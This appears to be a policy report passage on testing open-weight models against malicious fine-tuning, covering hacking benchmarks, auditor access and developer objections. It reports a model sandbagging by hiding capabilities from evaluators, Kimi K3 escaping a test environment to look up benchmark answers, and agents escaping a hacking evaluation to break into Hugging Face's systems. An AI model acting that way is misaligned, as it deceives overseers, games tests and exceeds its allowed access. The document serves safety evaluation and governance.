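Those comparison models are now more than a year old, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could get through a simulated network unaided. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so in a different simulation, in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, though nobody defends the network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, and step 28.5 for the best US models.

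The gap to closed models was still large on a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. A month later, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that, of the models it had tested on the same benchmark, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 beat both at finding known flaws.

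gpt-oss therefore probably adds little to attackers' current hacking abilities, even after fine-tuning. But this is also how the baseline creeps up, because a developer who now compares a new model with its open rivals starts from a much higher baseline than OpenAI did in 2025.

### What other developers report

A survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues included ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. The only tampering test the researchers found was OpenAI's. The documentation for six of the models mentioned selecting or filtering training data for safety, but none mentioned training to resist tampering. The researchers stress that developers may have taken precautions without reporting them.

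Recent recommendations go further than this practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would state whether tests have confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, and how much effort that takes.

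Some developers have since become more cautious about models being used for hacking. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release. Neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a fine-tuning test when describing these precautions.

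Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed this ability rising as it scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both for the open-weight release while keeping general programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

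According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The version trained with the material scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3 and the released version scored 47.7 points higher, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

These figures describe the model before anyone tampers with it. An attacker could fine-tune it on the missing kind of material, and Maier mentions no test of this when describing the announcement. Moonshot is well placed to run one because it can use its version trained with the material as a control. It could give both versions the same short training on exploits and measure how quickly the released one catches up. If it caught up almost at once, removing the material would hardly slow an attacker down.

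Moonshot justified the release by pointing out that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is marginal-risk reasoning with closed models as the baseline, so the permitted level rises whenever a closed developer releases something stronger. The comparison also ignores that a company can monitor the users of a closed model and cut them off, but nobody can do this once the weights have been downloaded.

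### What outside auditors need

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run a tampering test, but the result comes too late to prevent the release. Auditors can run only the tests that the developer allows before the weights are released, or at any time if the model stays closed. Limited access can change an audit's conclusion. In the sandbagging game, evaluators recognized Cedar's concealment only after they could fine-tune the model.

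Auditors have the most freedom if they hold the weights, but they can run many of the same tests with de facto white-box access, the controlled interface that Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe. An ordinary commercial fine-tuning service allows far fewer of these tests, partly because the provider may reject harmful training data.

With a version of the model that has had no refusal training, often called a helpful-only version, auditors would not have to remove the refusals themselves and risk damaging the model. If such a version does badly on a test of dangerous skills, refusals cannot be the reason. Auditors also benefit from control versions, such as one from before unlearning or one trained without data filtering.

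The computation needed for these attacks depends heavily on the model's size. The compressed weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at 4 bits each take up 1,400 gigabytes, so an auditor would need 18 such chips just to hold them. Training takes even more memory, and searching for the most damaging settings, as in TamperBench, multiplies the computation by the number of trials. Auditors also need time to find and fix mistakes in their attacks.

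### What auditors receive in practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should match the elicitation methods that realistic attackers could use, including fine-tuning. They should give evaluation teams enough computation, staff and time, and access to activations and gradients where appropriate. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers have much discretion in interpreting words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the code does not guarantee that an outside auditor can fine-tune a closed model.

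OpenAI let SecureBio, an outside group, directly test a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. METR and other outside experts who reviewed the method initially received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers for an hour. Reviewers can use such material to find gaps in a method, but not to check whether a different attack would have produced a more dangerous model.

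The review did improve the tests. OpenAI added training data on errors in lab protocols and a new test built from unpublished protocols, and it measured refusals separately from lack of skill. By its own count, OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to let the model choose among several attempts in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as done and METR considers only partly addressed.

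METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers from a passage about the missing criteria. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

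METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models also drew on confidential information. METR lists an unredacted copy of the report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, written answers and interviews with key employees. Casper, Ezell and colleagues would call this outside-the-box access, which helps auditors judge a developer's reasoning. Auditors still need access to the model itself to repeat the experiments.

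Government institutes can get deeper access to some models. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed US models, they tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off. This removes the filters around a model, but not necessarily the refusals trained into its weights. They tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a selection of tests. Their report includes no fine-tuning. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove in these tests. Further training might still have made it better at them.

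### Developers' objections

The most serious objection to sharing weights is theft. Someone could steal an auditor's copy, and a closed model whose weights leak becomes an open one. Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose that auditors work through a controlled interface or on secure computers at the developer's premises, so that the weights stay with the developer. An interface that returns activations still carries some risk. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe a related problem for models that run partly on a user's device, where an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers or train a copy of them. Nobody yet understands well how this risk depends on the model's size and design. A developer could reduce it by limiting how much data auditors take away and logging their requests.

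Developers also worry about trade secrets, because documents about training can be as valuable to a competitor as the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues note that auditors in some industries routinely handle confidential information and face legal penalties for leaking it. It is hard to protect secrets without giving the developer control over the findings. A fairer agreement than METR's might let the company remove defined categories of technical detail but require the published review to state what kind of information is missing.

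Few smaller developers could spend millions of dollars on attacking their own model. They could start with cheap attacks, such as a short fine-tuning run or removing the refusal direction, and pay for an expensive one only if the model has dangerous skills worth strengthening. Larger developers have less excuse for skipping the expensive attacks. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend between $1 million and $10 million, so a developer who can't afford a comparable test can't rule out what such an attacker would achieve. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

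Testing a model this way can also produce a more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their fine-tuned models private and published only a general description of the method, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the help to attackers. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones, which also limits how much dangerous text the tests produce. If a developer releases the original model openly, the fine-tuned version adds little long-term danger, because others can soon make their own. If the developer keeps the original closed, the fine-tuned version may be the most dangerous model it owns, and it needs at least as much protection as the original.

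A model being tested for hacking skills may break out of the test environment. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Neither escape required malicious fine-tuning. An auditor who trains a model to hack better should therefore cut it off from the internet, even though the test may then understate what the model could do for a real attacker, who would let it browse.
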